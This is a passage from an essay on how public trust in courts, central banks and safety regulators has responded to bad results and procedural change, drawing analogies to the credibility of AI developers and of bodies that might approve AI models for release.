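There was weak evidence that democratic values were rebuilding loyalty to the Court. When Gibson added three of these values to the model, it accounted for 44 percent of the variation in support instead of 26, and belief in the rule of law was the strongest predictor. But Gibson had not measured those values in July 2022, so nobody knows whether their link with support had ever weakened. Each survey also questioned different people, so we can't tell whether individuals changed their minds and then changed them back.

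In October 2023 Gibson ran another survey and found support at a new low. Some of the further fall may come from the method, since a different firm did the interviewing than in 2020. More interestingly, diffuse support had become much more closely connected with satisfaction with the Court's policies. In 2020 many people who disliked the Court's decisions were still loyal to it, but by 2023 many of them no longer were.

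In an experiment in a separate survey, Gibson measured participants' views of the Court before and after they read about an invented ruling that either legalised or outlawed nearly all abortions nationwide. An unwanted ruling clearly lowered specific support but hardly changed diffuse support. In July 2022, by contrast, 64 percent of those who opposed *Dobbs* had said that the Court should be abolished if it outlawed abortion in all circumstances. People may overestimate how much one more bad decision would change their minds, or those most likely to turn against the Court may already have done so before the experiment. Either way, the result fits the idea that loyalty erodes through repeated disappointments, which one invented ruling cannot reproduce.

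### The Court's standing in 2026

Trust in the courts has continued its long decline. Gallup found in July 2026 that 33 percent of Americans approved of the Supreme Court's work, the lowest figure since it first asked in 2000. The figure was 34 percent in September (Lotz 2026, *Americans' thumbs-down verdict on SCOTUS*). Gallup's polls between 1972 and 2021 always found that at least half the public had at least a fair amount of trust in the federal courts as a whole, but since 2022 fewer than half have. Among Democrats, the share fell from 58 percent in 2020 to 23 percent in 2026.

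Until recently the story was mostly one of the parties moving apart. In July 2025 the gap between Republican and Democratic approval reached 64 points, wider than after *Dobbs*, according to Bloomberg Law's *Partisan Gap in Public Views on Supreme Court Hits Record Level* (2025). The gap has narrowed since then, but only because Republicans have soured on the Court too:

| Poll | All adults | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Gap between parties |
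|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, July 2025 | 39% | 75% | 34% | 11% | 64 points |
| Gallup, July 2026 | 33% | 58% | 35% | 12% | 46 points |
| Marquette, early 2025 | 51% | 84% | 46% | 19% | 65 points |
| Marquette, September 2026 | 43% | 71% | 36% | 19% | 52 points |

The Marquette figures (Conway 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*) are well above Gallup's. The difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, so comparisons make sense only within one pollster's series. Both series show the same movement among Republicans.

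Gallup suggested that Republicans were frustrated with rulings against President Trump on tariffs and birthright citizenship, according to Axios' *Supreme Court joins Trump, Congress in job approval slump* (2026). Stohr, in *Trump's attacks fuel Supreme Court's sinking public approval*, pointed to Trump's angry responses to those defeats. A Marquette Law School poll (2026) fits neither explanation neatly. Approval of the Court was 74 percent both among Republicans who thought it often ruled for Trump and among those who thought it rarely did. It was 82 percent among Republicans who approved of Trump and 43 percent among those who did not. A single poll cannot show what caused a change over a year, but this one is a reason not to attribute the whole fall in approval to disappointment with results.

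### Neutrality and repeated defeat

The Supreme Court's record partly supports the case for resting trust on process. Its reputation survived *Bush v. Gore* and other bitterly disputed rulings, while a company judged only by its results might have lost the public's trust. Why the Court's reputation later fell is harder to establish. People may have stopped believing that the justices were neutral, or one side may simply have grown tired of losing.

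In 2019, 64 percent of Americans said in a Marquette poll that Supreme Court justices were motivated mainly by the law rather than politics, according to TMJ4's *MU Poll*. By July 2026, only 42 percent thought so. The share who thought politics was the main motive had risen 6 points in the previous two months, with increases among Republicans, independents and Democrats. Yet when Marquette described 13 of the term's rulings, a majority favoured 11 of them. People who agree with most of a court's decisions but still think it political are not judging it by results alone.

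But beliefs about neutrality partly depend on results. Williams and Christiani cite a finding by Shana Gadarian and Logan Strother that people who agree with the Court's decisions see its work as more legal, while people who disagree see it as more political. The party split in the July poll fits this finding, since 57 percent of Republicans and only 26 percent of Democrats thought the law mainly guided the justices. Surveys can't fully separate the two explanations, because a group that keeps losing will take its losses as evidence of bias, sometimes correctly.

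There is some evidence that the public's loss of trust in the US Supreme Court was partly justified. In *A decade-long longitudinal survey*, Jessee, Malhotra and Sen (2022) asked members of the public about the same policy issues that were before the justices. They found that since 2020 the Court had become much more conservative than the public. Many people underestimated how conservative it was, which made them less willing to change the institution, so part of their earlier loyalty rested on a mistake. A court may lean to one side and still apply the law honestly, but for people who had thought this one was near the middle, some loss of trust was a response to the evidence.

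Most people who lost trust in the Court did not want to abolish it. *A Single Case, Lasting Consequences*, by Martins de Oliveira and Gill, reports a 2024 survey of 3,224 adults in five western states that scored support for the Court from 0 to 1 on several questions. The average was 0.59 on whether to keep the Court, but only 0.32 on whether it is impartial. In Marquette's September 2026 poll, 89 percent favoured enforcing a strict ethics code for the justices and 79 percent favoured limited terms. These are demands for a better process. A flawed process that people can imagine repairing has an advantage over a bad safety record, which nobody can undo.

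### Why a developer is not a court

Supreme Court justices settle disputes between other people and are paid the same whoever wins. An AI developer that reviews its own model for release earns a great deal of money if it approves the model. It therefore cannot offer the neutrality on which public support for a court depends, however carefully its staff follow the rules. The Supreme Court lost support when people came to suspect the justices of political motives, which the justices deny, whereas a developer's commercial motive is openly known.

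A court is better compared to the independent body that oversees Developer B. That body could be neutral, but it would start with almost no public goodwill. Children do not learn in school to respect AI inspectors, and people who disliked an early decision would have no long tradition to reassure them. The body might have to earn loyalty by explaining its decisions and admitting errors while the stakes were still fairly low.

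A body that approves AI models for release would also run into Gibson's problem of sustained losing. If nearly all new models were safe enough, it would approve nearly all of them, and people who wanted AI development to slow down would lose nearly every time. It could not keep both sides loyal by ruling for each in turn, because whether a model is dangerous does not depend on who won last time. It could still let the losing side win smaller points, such as conditions on a release or an agreement to reopen a decision if new evidence appeared.

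Appointments also matter, since a change in membership moved the Court to the right. In the term that ended in summer 2026, the Court ruled that presidents may remove the heads of independent agencies, though not members of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. An American AI regulator set up as a typical independent agency might therefore struggle to convince people that its judgements would outlast an election.

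Courts are also a poor guide to trust in AI because no later event proves a constitutional ruling right or wrong, so the public has little besides the process to go on. If a body approves an AI model that then helps someone attack a hospital's computers, people learn something about both the model and the body's judgement. From the first serious incident onward, the body's standing would depend partly on its results.

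## Central banks: trust after inflation

The public can judge a central bank by both its procedures and its results. In most rich democracies, the law lets the bank set interest rates without the government's permission, and the bank aims for a published inflation target, usually 2 percent. A separate statistics office reports inflation, normally every month. Many central banks missed their targets by a wide margin from 2021 to 2023, so they are a good case for studying what happens to trust when results are bad but the procedure stays in place.

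### Why people doubt a promise of low inflation

A government that promises low inflation can gain by breaking the promise. If prices rise faster than workers and employers expected when they agreed on wages, labour becomes cheaper and firms hire more people. The government's debts also shrink in real terms. But workers who see this coming will ask for higher wages in advance, so the country gets the inflation without the extra jobs.

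Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that this can happen even when policymakers are well informed and want what the public wants. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody build houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will not pay for dams. Once the houses exist, however, protecting them is the sensible choice. People know this, so they build, and the government pays for the dams.

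An AI developer's promise to hold back a dangerous model has the same weakness. The promise is easy to keep before such a model exists, but much harder once the model is ready and a rival is about to release its own. Outsiders could therefore have good reason to doubt the promise even if the developer was sincere when it made it.

Kydland and Prescott recommended rules that are simple enough for everyone to see when a policymaker breaks them, and hard to change except in an emergency. For example, they suggested that Congress could pass monetary policy rules that took effect only after two years. An AI company's safety framework lacks the protection of such a delay if the company can rewrite it the week before a release.

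### How far reputation can enforce a promise

A policymaker who makes promises year after year also has a reputation to lose. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how much that fear can achieve. In their model the cost to society in any year is

*z* = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ),

where π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, *a* measures the harm inflation does, and *b* measures the benefit of a surprise. A policymaker who takes expectations as given keeps the cost lowest by choosing π = *b*/*a*. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 10, that is 10 percent.

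| What happens | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe a promise of zero, and the policymaker keeps it | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| People believe the promise, and the policymaker breaks it | 0% | 10% | −50 |
| People do not believe the promise | 10% | 10% | 50 |

The policymaker therefore gains 50 points by breaking a promise that people believe. In the model, people then expect 10 percent inflation the next year, which loses the policymaker 50 points, and after that they trust the policymaker again. But policymakers care somewhat less about next year than about this one. If they give next year's loss a weight of 0.9, it counts for only 45 points, and they still gain by breaking the promise. People can work this out, so they never believe a promise of zero inflation.

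The public would believe a less ambitious promise. The lowest inflation rate that reputation can sustain is (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*), where *q* is the weight on next year. With *q* at 0.9 this is about 0.5 percent, and with *q* at 0.5 it is about 3.3 percent. Reputation is therefore weakest when the present matters most. Barro and Gordon's example is a war, and a race between AI developers could have a similar effect. They also note that reputation stops working if everyone knows which round is last. A developer that thinks its next model will decide the race has little reason to care what people think of it afterwards.

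The model also gives a reason not to restore trust immediately after a broken promise. If people forgave at once, policymakers would lose nothing by breaking promises, so nobody would believe their promises. In the simplest version, permanent distrust would be the best deterrent. But inflation also depends on events that no policymaker controls, so people will sometimes punish a policymaker who kept the promise. A limited period of distrust is then probably best.

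### Conservative bankers, independence and contracts

Institutional design reduces the temptation to create surprise inflation instead of relying on fear of the consequences. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. Such a banker gains less from a surprise, so people find a promise of low inflation easier to believe. But a banker who cares too little about jobs will respond badly to a shock such as a jump in oil prices, and employment will swing more than it needs to. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker gives inflation a large but finite extra weight. By analogy, a body that approves AI models might do best with members somewhat more cautious than the public, provided they still consider the harm of delaying a useful model.

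A conservative banker is no use if the government can overrule or dismiss them as soon as interest rates become unpopular, so the law gives central bankers long terms and protection from removal. The economist Carl Walsh later suggested a contract that penalises the banker in proportion to inflation. Such a contract needs a reliable measure, and nobody has one for the risk that an AI model will cause a catastrophe.

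Independence seems to help, though slowly. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) finds that inflation becomes less variable about five years after countries make their central banks independent. But the US Federal Reserve was already independent in the 1970s, when American inflation went above 10 percent. Forecasters at that time became much less certain about inflation when they expected it to be higher. According to the same paper, this link faded with the disinflation of the early 1980s, when the Fed's chair, Paul Volcker, raised interest rates sharply. The Fed did not announce a numerical inflation target until 2012. Legal independence allowed Volcker to make unpopular decisions, but forecasters became more confident only after the Fed had acted on that independence.

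Some economists value central bank independence for reasons other than its results. In a CFM Survey of macroeconomists some years ago, fewer than half agreed that less independence would lead to higher inflation, yet almost all wanted to keep central banks independent. That resembles the difference between the evidential and moral arguments for legitimate process, although the respondents may have had other reasons.

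### What central bankers think builds credibility

In 2000 the economist Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, published a survey asking central bank governors how a central bank earns credibility. According to Ehrmann's *Trust in Central Banks* (2024), they ranked "establishing a history of living up to its word" first. *Credibility and Transparency of Central Banks* (2004) reports a similar survey of private-sector economists, who named a history of honesty and a high degree of independence as the best ways to earn credibility.

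These answers put track record slightly ahead of procedure, but the governors were ranking a record of kept promises. Such a record is evidence of integrity, whereas inflation also depends on luck and can turn out badly for a bank that kept its word or well for one that ignored its own rules. Outsiders can compile a record of kept promises only if the bank has said in advance what it will do, so a published target is part of what makes the record informative.

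The governors did not put independence first, even though they benefit from it. But they had in mind investors, wage negotiators and others who follow central banks closely and whose expectations matter most for monetary policy. Ehrmann describes two studies of how such people behave. In one, the European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the euro countries, began to gain credibility with its policy decisions, particularly its first rate increase. In the other, investors had to relearn how the Fed responds to inflation after years of near-zero interest rates, and did so once the Fed started raising rates.

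### Trust in the European Central Bank after 2008

The general public judges central banks differently. The Eurobarometer, the EU's regular opinion survey, asks people whether they tend to trust the ECB. Ehrmann, who works at the ECB, calculates net trust by subtracting the share who tend not to trust it from the share who do. Net trust stayed at around 20 to 30 points during the ECB's first decade. It fell to about −20 after the 2008 global financial crisis and the debt crisis that followed in several euro countries. It then recovered slowly and was still below its earlier level in autumn 2023.

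The ECB's job is to keep prices stable, and it had not lost control of them. A study of 1999 to 2010 that Ehrmann cites found that trust in the ECB rose with economic growth and fell with unemployment and government debt. After accounting for those conditions, it found that deviations of inflation from the target made no difference. People also judged the bank by their own country's economy, although it is responsible for the euro area as a whole. Another study found that the severity of each country's banking problems explained a substantial part of the fall in trust.

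Trust therefore followed results, but mostly results outside the ECB's mandate. If people judge AI developers the same way, a company with a sound safety record could lose their trust because AI has put their neighbours out of work.

Many respondents also do not distinguish between institutions. The Eurobarometer covers trust in the EU, the European Commission, the European Parliament and the ECB, and the share of people who give the same answer for all four has risen from 28 percent in the first six years that the survey included the ECB to 58 percent. A fall in trust in the ECB may therefore reflect disappointment with the EU as a whole. An AI developer could likewise lose trust because of a competitor's incident and have no failure of its own to fix.

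### After the inflation of 2021 to 2023

Inflation peaked at 9.1 percent in the United States in June 2022, and at 10.6 percent in the euro area and 11.1 percent in Britain that October. Ehrmann describes two further failures: central banks kept underestimating inflation in their forecasts, and some raised interest rates earlier than they had led people to expect. Australia's central bank had said it did not expect to raise rates until 2024, but raised them in May 2022. Borrowers who had taken out a mortgage on the strength of that statement could see a broken promise, whereas a missed inflation target may look like bad luck or poor skill. The bank had in effect made two commitments, one about interest rates and one about inflation, and could no longer keep both.

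The Bank of England regularly asks people whether they are satisfied with how it sets interest rates to control inflation. In the early 2000s the satisfied outnumbered the dissatisfied by 40 to 50 points, and before the inflation surge they still did by 20 to 30 points. In the third quarter of 2023 the dissatisfied outnumbered the satisfied by 20 points. Satisfaction had kept dropping even though British inflation had been falling for most of a year and was below 7 percent. One likely reason is that lower inflation does not bring prices back down, and the high interest rates that reduced it were also painful.

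Net trust in the ECB hardly moved in the Eurobarometer, but trust fell in the ECB's own consumer survey and in a survey in the Netherlands. The answer options may explain part of the difference. The Eurobarometer lets people answer only that they tend to trust or tend not to, while the ECB's survey uses a scale from 0 to 10, so someone who moved from 8 to 6 might still "tend to trust" the bank. In the United States, Gallup's measure of confidence in the Fed fell to its lowest level since the series began in 2001, according to Livewire Markets' *Confidence in central banks takes a hit*.

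There is less evidence that trust recovered once inflation fell. Ehrmann's British series reached its low point in 2023, which implies some improvement afterwards. Euronews (2025) reported that 52 percent of Europeans tended to trust the EU in spring 2025, the highest share since 2007. Trust in the ECB may have risen too, but so many people give the same answer for every EU institution that a rise would be little evidence of how the public viewed the bank's handling of inflation. The experience after 2008 suggests a slow and partial recovery, and Ehrmann cites research finding that trust takes longer to recover than economic growth.

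People's inflation expectations held up better than their stated trust in central banks. US inflation fell to about 3 percent within a year of its peak without a recession, which would have been difficult if households and firms had stopped believing that inflation would come down. In 2026, energy prices pushed euro-area inflation from 1.9 percent in February to 3.0 percent in April (ECB, 2026). Consumers' median estimate of inflation over the previous year rose from 3.5 to 4.0 percent between March and April, but their expectation for five years ahead stayed at 2.4 percent (Cyprus Mail, *consumer inflation perceptions jump while growth outlook weakens*, 2026).

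Stable inflation expectations near the target are closer to what Earle calls confidence than to relational trust. People can dislike a central bank, think it has done badly, and still expect it to control inflation eventually, because the law obliges it to and it has done so before. This is the closest equivalent in economics to the diffuse support that the Supreme Court once had. Stable expectations don't prove that either the legal mandate or the track record produced them, since both were in place.

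Explaining decisions also seems to help. Ehrmann and colleagues ran a randomised experiment in the ECB's consumer survey. People who learned only what the inflation target was thought it more likely that the ECB would keep prices stable, but the effect soon vanished and did not appear among those who knew little about finance. The effect was larger and lasted longer among people who also learned why the target existed and how it helps the bank steady the economy, and it reached those with little financial knowledge. Published reasons are one element of process legitimacy, so this is some evidence that they affect confidence as well as fairness. After its forecasts failed, the ECB published analyses of what had gone wrong, and other research suggests that such communication partly offsets the loss of credibility.

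### The dispute over the Federal Reserve

In the dispute over the Fed's independence, the threat was to procedure. In 2025 President Trump tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which Cook denies. She says the real issue was her refusal to give in to political pressure over interest rates (Sherman, 2026, *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now*). On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed her to stay in office while she fights the case, the same day it ruled on the heads of other independent agencies.

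The vote was five to four, and the wider legal question remains open, according to *Supreme Court blocks Trump's bid to fire Fed Governor Lisa Cook* (Almazora, 2026). The Court accepted that the Fed has some independence but did not define how much, according to *What the Supreme Court's ruling in the Cook case means for Federal Reserve independence* (Rugaber, 2026). A change of one vote would have removed much of the force of a procedure that had lasted for decades.

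It is hard to isolate what this did to trust or to inflation expectations, because inflation had already been above the Fed's target for more than four years when the dispute began, and new tariffs were raising prices at the same time. Trump's criticism of the Fed during his first term is a cleaner test, because inflation was then close to 2 percent. Ehrmann cites several studies finding that Trump's tweets about the Fed affected asset prices, and one finding that they affected even consumers' long-term inflation expectations. So threats to the procedure influenced inflation expectations while the record was still good.

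They were right to pay attention, because if independence takes about five years to make inflation steadier, its loss might also take years to show up in the inflation figures, which would look reassuring in the meantime. The same could happen at an AI developer that dismissed its internal critics or cut its safety testing. Its record would stay clean until it released a model whose flaws the old tests would have caught.

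A legal guarantee also needs public support. In a dataset covering 118 central banks in the 2010s, about 10 percent came under political pressure in an average year, nearly always to loosen policy. Strong legal independence did not prevent this. In Europe, politicians were more likely to press the ECB for looser policy when public trust in it was low. By contrast, West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, had gained trust by holding firm in disputes with governments. In 1974 Chancellor Helmut Schmidt told party leaders that a public conflict with it would be useless because "public opinion would not stand on our side". A bad record may therefore endanger a good procedure by leaving it with few defenders. This only partly explains the Fed's case, because Trump was already attacking it when inflation was low.

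### A score that someone else keeps

Reputation could discipline central banks because everyone soon finds out how much prices have risen, and the bank does not produce the figure. But the reliability of a track record depends on the independence of whoever keeps it, and that independence needs protection. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the main US inflation index, after a weak jobs report.

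Most promises by AI developers are harder to check than an inflation target. If a company skips a safety test, outsiders may never know. In Barro and Gordon's example, if the public discovered only one broken promise in ten, the expected punishment would count for 4.5 points instead of 45. The lowest inflation rate that reputation could sustain would then rise from about 0.5 percent to about 8.3 percent, close to the 10 percent that would result with no promise. Outside inspectors who raised the chance of discovery would make a developer's concern for its reputation far more effective.

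Many central banks also supervise commercial banks, a job that resembles AI safety more closely. Ehrmann notes that successful supervision goes unnoticed because nothing happens, while a single failure gets heavy coverage and can damage trust in the whole institution. Years without a bank failure prove little about the quality of supervision, and the same is true of an AI developer's years without a catastrophe. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 under the Fed's supervision. In its own review, the Fed concluded that its supervisors had known of serious weaknesses and had not acted forcefully enough.

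## Safety and health regulators: trust after accidents and epidemics

Aviation, nuclear and health regulators, like bank supervisors, get most of their public attention when something goes wrong. They are the nearest equivalent of a body that would oversee AI developers, because they judge technical risks that most people cannot. Since 2011, a nuclear accident, two air crashes and a pandemic have tested Japan's nuclear regulator and the main American aviation and health agencies.

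### Why people trusted the CDC during the pandemic

In February 2022, as the American death toll from COVID-19 passed 900,000, SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues surveyed 4,208 US adults about why they did or did not trust public health agencies (*Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*, 2023). Each person was randomly assigned questions about either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which leads the national response to epidemics, or a state or local health department. Of those asked about the CDC, 42 percent trusted it a great deal to give accurate information about the outbreak. These people then rated ten possible reasons for their trust, drawn at random from a list of 14, as a major reason, a minor reason or no reason. People with less trust did the same with a list of reasons for doubt.

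| Reason for trusting the CDC a great deal | Major reason | Reason for trusting it less | Major reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| It followed valid research | 94% | Political influence | 74% |
| It had the experts | 92% | Too many conflicting recommendations | 73% |
| It made vaccines and tests widely available | 83% | Private-sector influence | 60% |
| It gave clear recommendations | 79% | Inconsistency in following valid research | 51% |
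| It did a good job controlling the spread | 49% | It did not do enough to stop the spread | 35% |

Both groups gave more weight to how the agency worked than to its success against the virus. SteelFisher and colleagues conclude that health leaders can keep public trust without containing an outbreak immediately, as long as they provide resources and clear, consistent advice.

The survey is weaker evidence for process than the gap between 94 and 49 percent suggests. People may not know their own reasons for trusting an agency, or may prefer to give respectable ones. Someone who already trusts an agency will tend to credit it with following good research without having checked, much as the Swedish participants thought a process fairer when they liked its result. Because the survey was taken at a single time, it cannot show that belief in the CDC's science came before trust in the CDC. It also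 asked about trust in the agency's *information*, which makes expertise a more natural answer than success in stopping disease. And 83 percent named making vaccines available, which is a kind of result.

The finding is also difficult to apply to AI developers because they make any model of theirs that causes harm, whereas the CDC did not create the virus. A person could think the CDC had done its job even though the outcome was terrible. The CDC is therefore a better guide to how people might judge an independent body that oversees developers, though even that body would have contributed to the harm if it had approved the model.

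### American health agencies up to 2026

Gallup has asked Americans since 2003 whether the CDC is doing an excellent or good job. The share who thought so fell from 60 percent in 2013 to 50 percent in November 2014, weeks after a patient with Ebola infected two nurses in a Dallas hospital. By December 2017 it had risen to 66 percent. The U.S. outbreak was small and brief and disrupted few people's lives.

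COVID-19 did lasting damage to Americans' opinion of the CDC. The share who viewed the agency favorably fell from 64 percent in 2019 to 40 percent in 2021, and it was still 40 percent in 2024. Among Republicans, it fell from 70 to 16 percent between 2019 and 2021, according to *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026).

Another series of polls was much steadier. *One Year In* (2026), from the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, reports that the share of adults who trusted the CDC's health recommendations at least somewhat stayed between 74 and 78 percent from February 2022 to spring 2025. The series starts after the first fall, so it could not have recorded that drop. It also measures something different, since people can think an agency has performed badly and still follow its advice on vaccines.

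Then trust in those recommendations dropped from 77 percent to 50 percent in a single year, without a new pandemic. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had become health secretary, overhauled the CDC's leadership and narrowed its recommendations for routine vaccines. In the same spring 2026 poll, 68 percent thought that leaders' personal beliefs had too much influence on federal health recommendations. A few weeks after the administration cut the list of vaccines recommended for all children, KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that trust in the CDC was at its lowest since the pandemic. KFF reported that by July trust had stopped falling but had not recovered. Its *Most Aren't Confident in the CDC and FDA* (2026) found that 56 percent of adults had little or no confidence in the federal health agencies' advice on childhood vaccines.

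The public seems to have been reacting to a change in procedure. Fewer vaccinations would take years to show up fully in disease statistics, so people could not yet have judged the new policy by its results. But the party split suggests another explanation, partisanship. Between 2025 and 2026, trust in the CDC's recommendations fell from 92 to 34 percent among Democrats and from 77 to 47 percent among independents, but rose slightly among Republicans, from 63 to 67 percent. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) found that ratings of most agencies had shifted along the same party lines, as they had after earlier changes of president.

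Partisanship does not fully explain the CDC's falling ratings. Only 32 percent of Republicans rated its work as excellent or good in September 2026, less than half the share in 2019, when the same president was in office. Becker's Hospital Review's *Public confidence in federal health agencies falls for 2nd year* (2026) reported that, in a February 2026 survey of 1,650 adults, 67 percent had confidence in career scientists at the federal health agencies and 43 percent in the agencies' leaders. Someone who objected only to the party in power would have had less reason to distinguish between the two groups.

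The loss of trust spread to agencies that Kennedy does not run. Trust in state health departments fell from 80 to 66 percent within the year, and trust in local ones fell from 82 to 70 percent. These drops were about half the size of the CDC's, which suggests that people only partly distinguished between the agencies.

Measured trust in the CDC depends on how the question is asked. In September 2026, only 26 percent told Gallup that it was doing an excellent or good job. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports that a few weeks later 47 percent told the Pew Research Center that they had a favourable opinion of it. Gallup lets lukewarm respondents answer "only fair", while Pew's question pushes them towards a favourable or unfavourable answer. A developer or regulator that wanted to show that trust had recovered could therefore produce most of the apparent increase by citing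 a different pollster.

*Trust in scientific institutions and experts* (Jallinoja, Vento and Väliverronen, 2024) used five surveys of Finns between April 2020 and March 2022, with 5,448 responses in all. More and more Finns thought that the national health institute, a research body under the health ministry, was handling the Covid-19 crisis well, although critics had accused it early on of underestimating the virus. Opinion of the ministry dipped early and recovered later. In autumn 2021 the institute openly disagreed with the ministry and argued for looser restrictions, so Finns could see that it was not simply repeating the government's position.

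That visible independence may have helped, but Finland also had good results. It recorded 5,050 deaths attributed mainly to COVID-19 by the end of 2022, or about 900 per million people, against more than 3,000 per million in the United States. In addition, no major Finnish party opposed vaccination. The effect of an independent institute therefore cannot be separated from the effects of fewer deaths and calmer politics in Finland's case.

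### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, had an excellent safety record. No American airline had a major passenger crash between February 2009 and January 2025, and in 2017 nobody in the world died in the crash of a large passenger jet. During those years, however, the FAA left more and more of the certification of new aircraft to their manufacturers. Boeing employees checked Boeing's designs on the agency's behalf, while Boeing paid and managed them. The FAA had sensible reasons for this arrangement, because a manufacturer's engineers know the plane best and the agency could not hire enough people to repeat their work.

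Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with a new Airbus model, and wanted airlines to switch to it without costly retraining. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of a million dollars a plane if pilots needed simulator sessions. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and in some steep manoeuvres they tended to push the nose up. Boeing added software that moved the tail to push the nose back down. The software relied on a single sensor, and if that sensor failed, it could force the nose down repeatedly. The safety assessment that Boeing gave the FAA understated how far the final version could move the tail. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

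On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. FAA staff then estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, or one every two or three years. The agency reminded pilots how to respond to the fault and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The public did not learn of the estimate until a congressional hearing that December.

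Weaker FAA checks on new designs did not show up in the agency's accident record because the record covered planes certified years or decades earlier, and a new design could affect it only after carrying passengers for a while. Pilots and mechanics also catch many faults, so a design can be worse than its accident rate suggests. The Boeing 737 MAX shared its name and much of its structure with a plane that had a long safe history, but the part that caused its crashes was new. An AI developer's new model resembles its predecessors in the same misleading way.

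Foreign regulators were the first to stop trusting the FAA. They normally accept its approval of an American plane after limited checks of their own. China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March 2019 and the European Union did so a day later, while the FAA was still defending the plane. The FAA grounded it on 13 March. Europe's regulator then ran its own review and cleared the redesigned plane in January 2021, two months after the FAA had.

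In December 2020 Congress reformed the system but still let manufacturers' employees do certification work for the FAA. The agency now approves their appointment, assigns its own advisers to them, and can punish managers who pressure them. Companies must also disclose more about software that can override a pilot. The FAA had already taken back the final inspection of each new MAX from Boeing, and it began to return part of that work in September 2025.

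A reform written after one accident tends to cover the causes of that accident. Congress's earlier reforms had concentrated on how the FAA approves designs. In January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new Alaska Airlines MAX in flight because workers at Boeing's factory had not put back the four bolts that held it. Nobody died. This failure was in manufacturing, where accident investigators also found the FAA's oversight ineffective.

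Surveys cannot show how much public trust the FAA lost over the two crashes, because pollsters seldom asked about the agency beforehand. Even Gallup's 2024 ratings of 15 federal bodies left it out. Shortly after the Alaska Airlines accident, a poll by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC found that only about 20 percent of Americans had a great deal of confidence in federal agencies to maintain air safety, while 62 percent had at least a moderate amount (AP-NORC, 2024). A year later, the share with at least a moderate amount had fallen to 55 percent (AP-NORC, 2025).

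The second poll came a week after an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Washington and killed 67 people, so a fall of 7 points is small. Some of it may have had nothing to do with aviation, since the share of people who thought cars were safe fell by 9 points, while the share who thought planes were safe fell by 7. Confidence in airlines stayed at 74 percent and in pilots at 84 percent. People seem to trust those whose skill they can picture more than a distant regulator that checks paperwork.

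In September 2025, fewer than 35 percent of Americans rated the FAA's work as excellent or good. A year later 43 percent did, making the FAA one of the best-rated agencies on Gallup's list. The rise could be a response to a quieter year, new management or politics. The certification reform is an unlikely cause because it came nearly six years earlier.

### Fukushima and Japan's nuclear regulator

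Japan replaced its nuclear regulator after the Fukushima Daiichi disaster. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant and knocked out its cooling, and three reactors melted down. Japan had run nuclear power stations since 1966 without a meltdown, but there were reasons to worry that this record did not show. In 2002 the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), admitted that it had falsified inspection records for years. When a whistleblower reported the falsification, officials passed his name to the company. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could reach the plant, which was designed for less than 6. The company did not strengthen the plant, and told the regulator about the estimate only four days before the disaster.

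Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. Its officials could expect to move between jobs regulating the industry and jobs promoting it. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that the regulator had come to serve the companies it was supposed to control.

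In September 2012 Japan abolished the agency and created the Nuclear Regulation Authority. The prime minister appoints its five commissioners with parliament's consent, the law guarantees their independence, and they broadcast their meetings. A new rule limited staff transfers back to the ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2013 the authority issued much stricter safety standards and applied them to existing plants as well as new ones, so every reactor in the country needed new approval.

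Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority has overruled the companies it regulates. It barred TEPCO from operating its largest plant, Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, from 2021 to 2023 because of poor security. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because there might be an active fault underneath. By the end of 2025, only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the Fukushima disaster were running again.

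Public trust recovered much more slowly than the law changed. Japanese pollsters ask about restarting reactors more often than about the regulator, so the evidence is indirect. In polls by the newspaper *Asahi Shimbun*, opponents of restarting outnumbered supporters every year from 2013 to 2022. Supporters took the lead only in February 2023, by 51 to 42 percent, after the war in Ukraine had pushed up electricity bills. The shift may therefore reflect higher bills rather than more confidence that the regulator keeps nuclear power safe.

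Some judges and local politicians also wanted more than the authority's approval. In 2016 a court in Otsu ordered two reactors at Takahama to stop, although they had met the new standards, and a higher court let them run again a year later. By custom, a restart also needs the consent of the prefecture's governor. The authority found two reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa fit to run in December 2017, but the governor of Niigata did not agree until November 2025. The item that most reassured Slovic's students was a local board with the power to close a nuclear plant, and the governors hold something close to that power. Residents who know that their governor can refuse a restart may find it easier to accept a regulator they do not fully trust.

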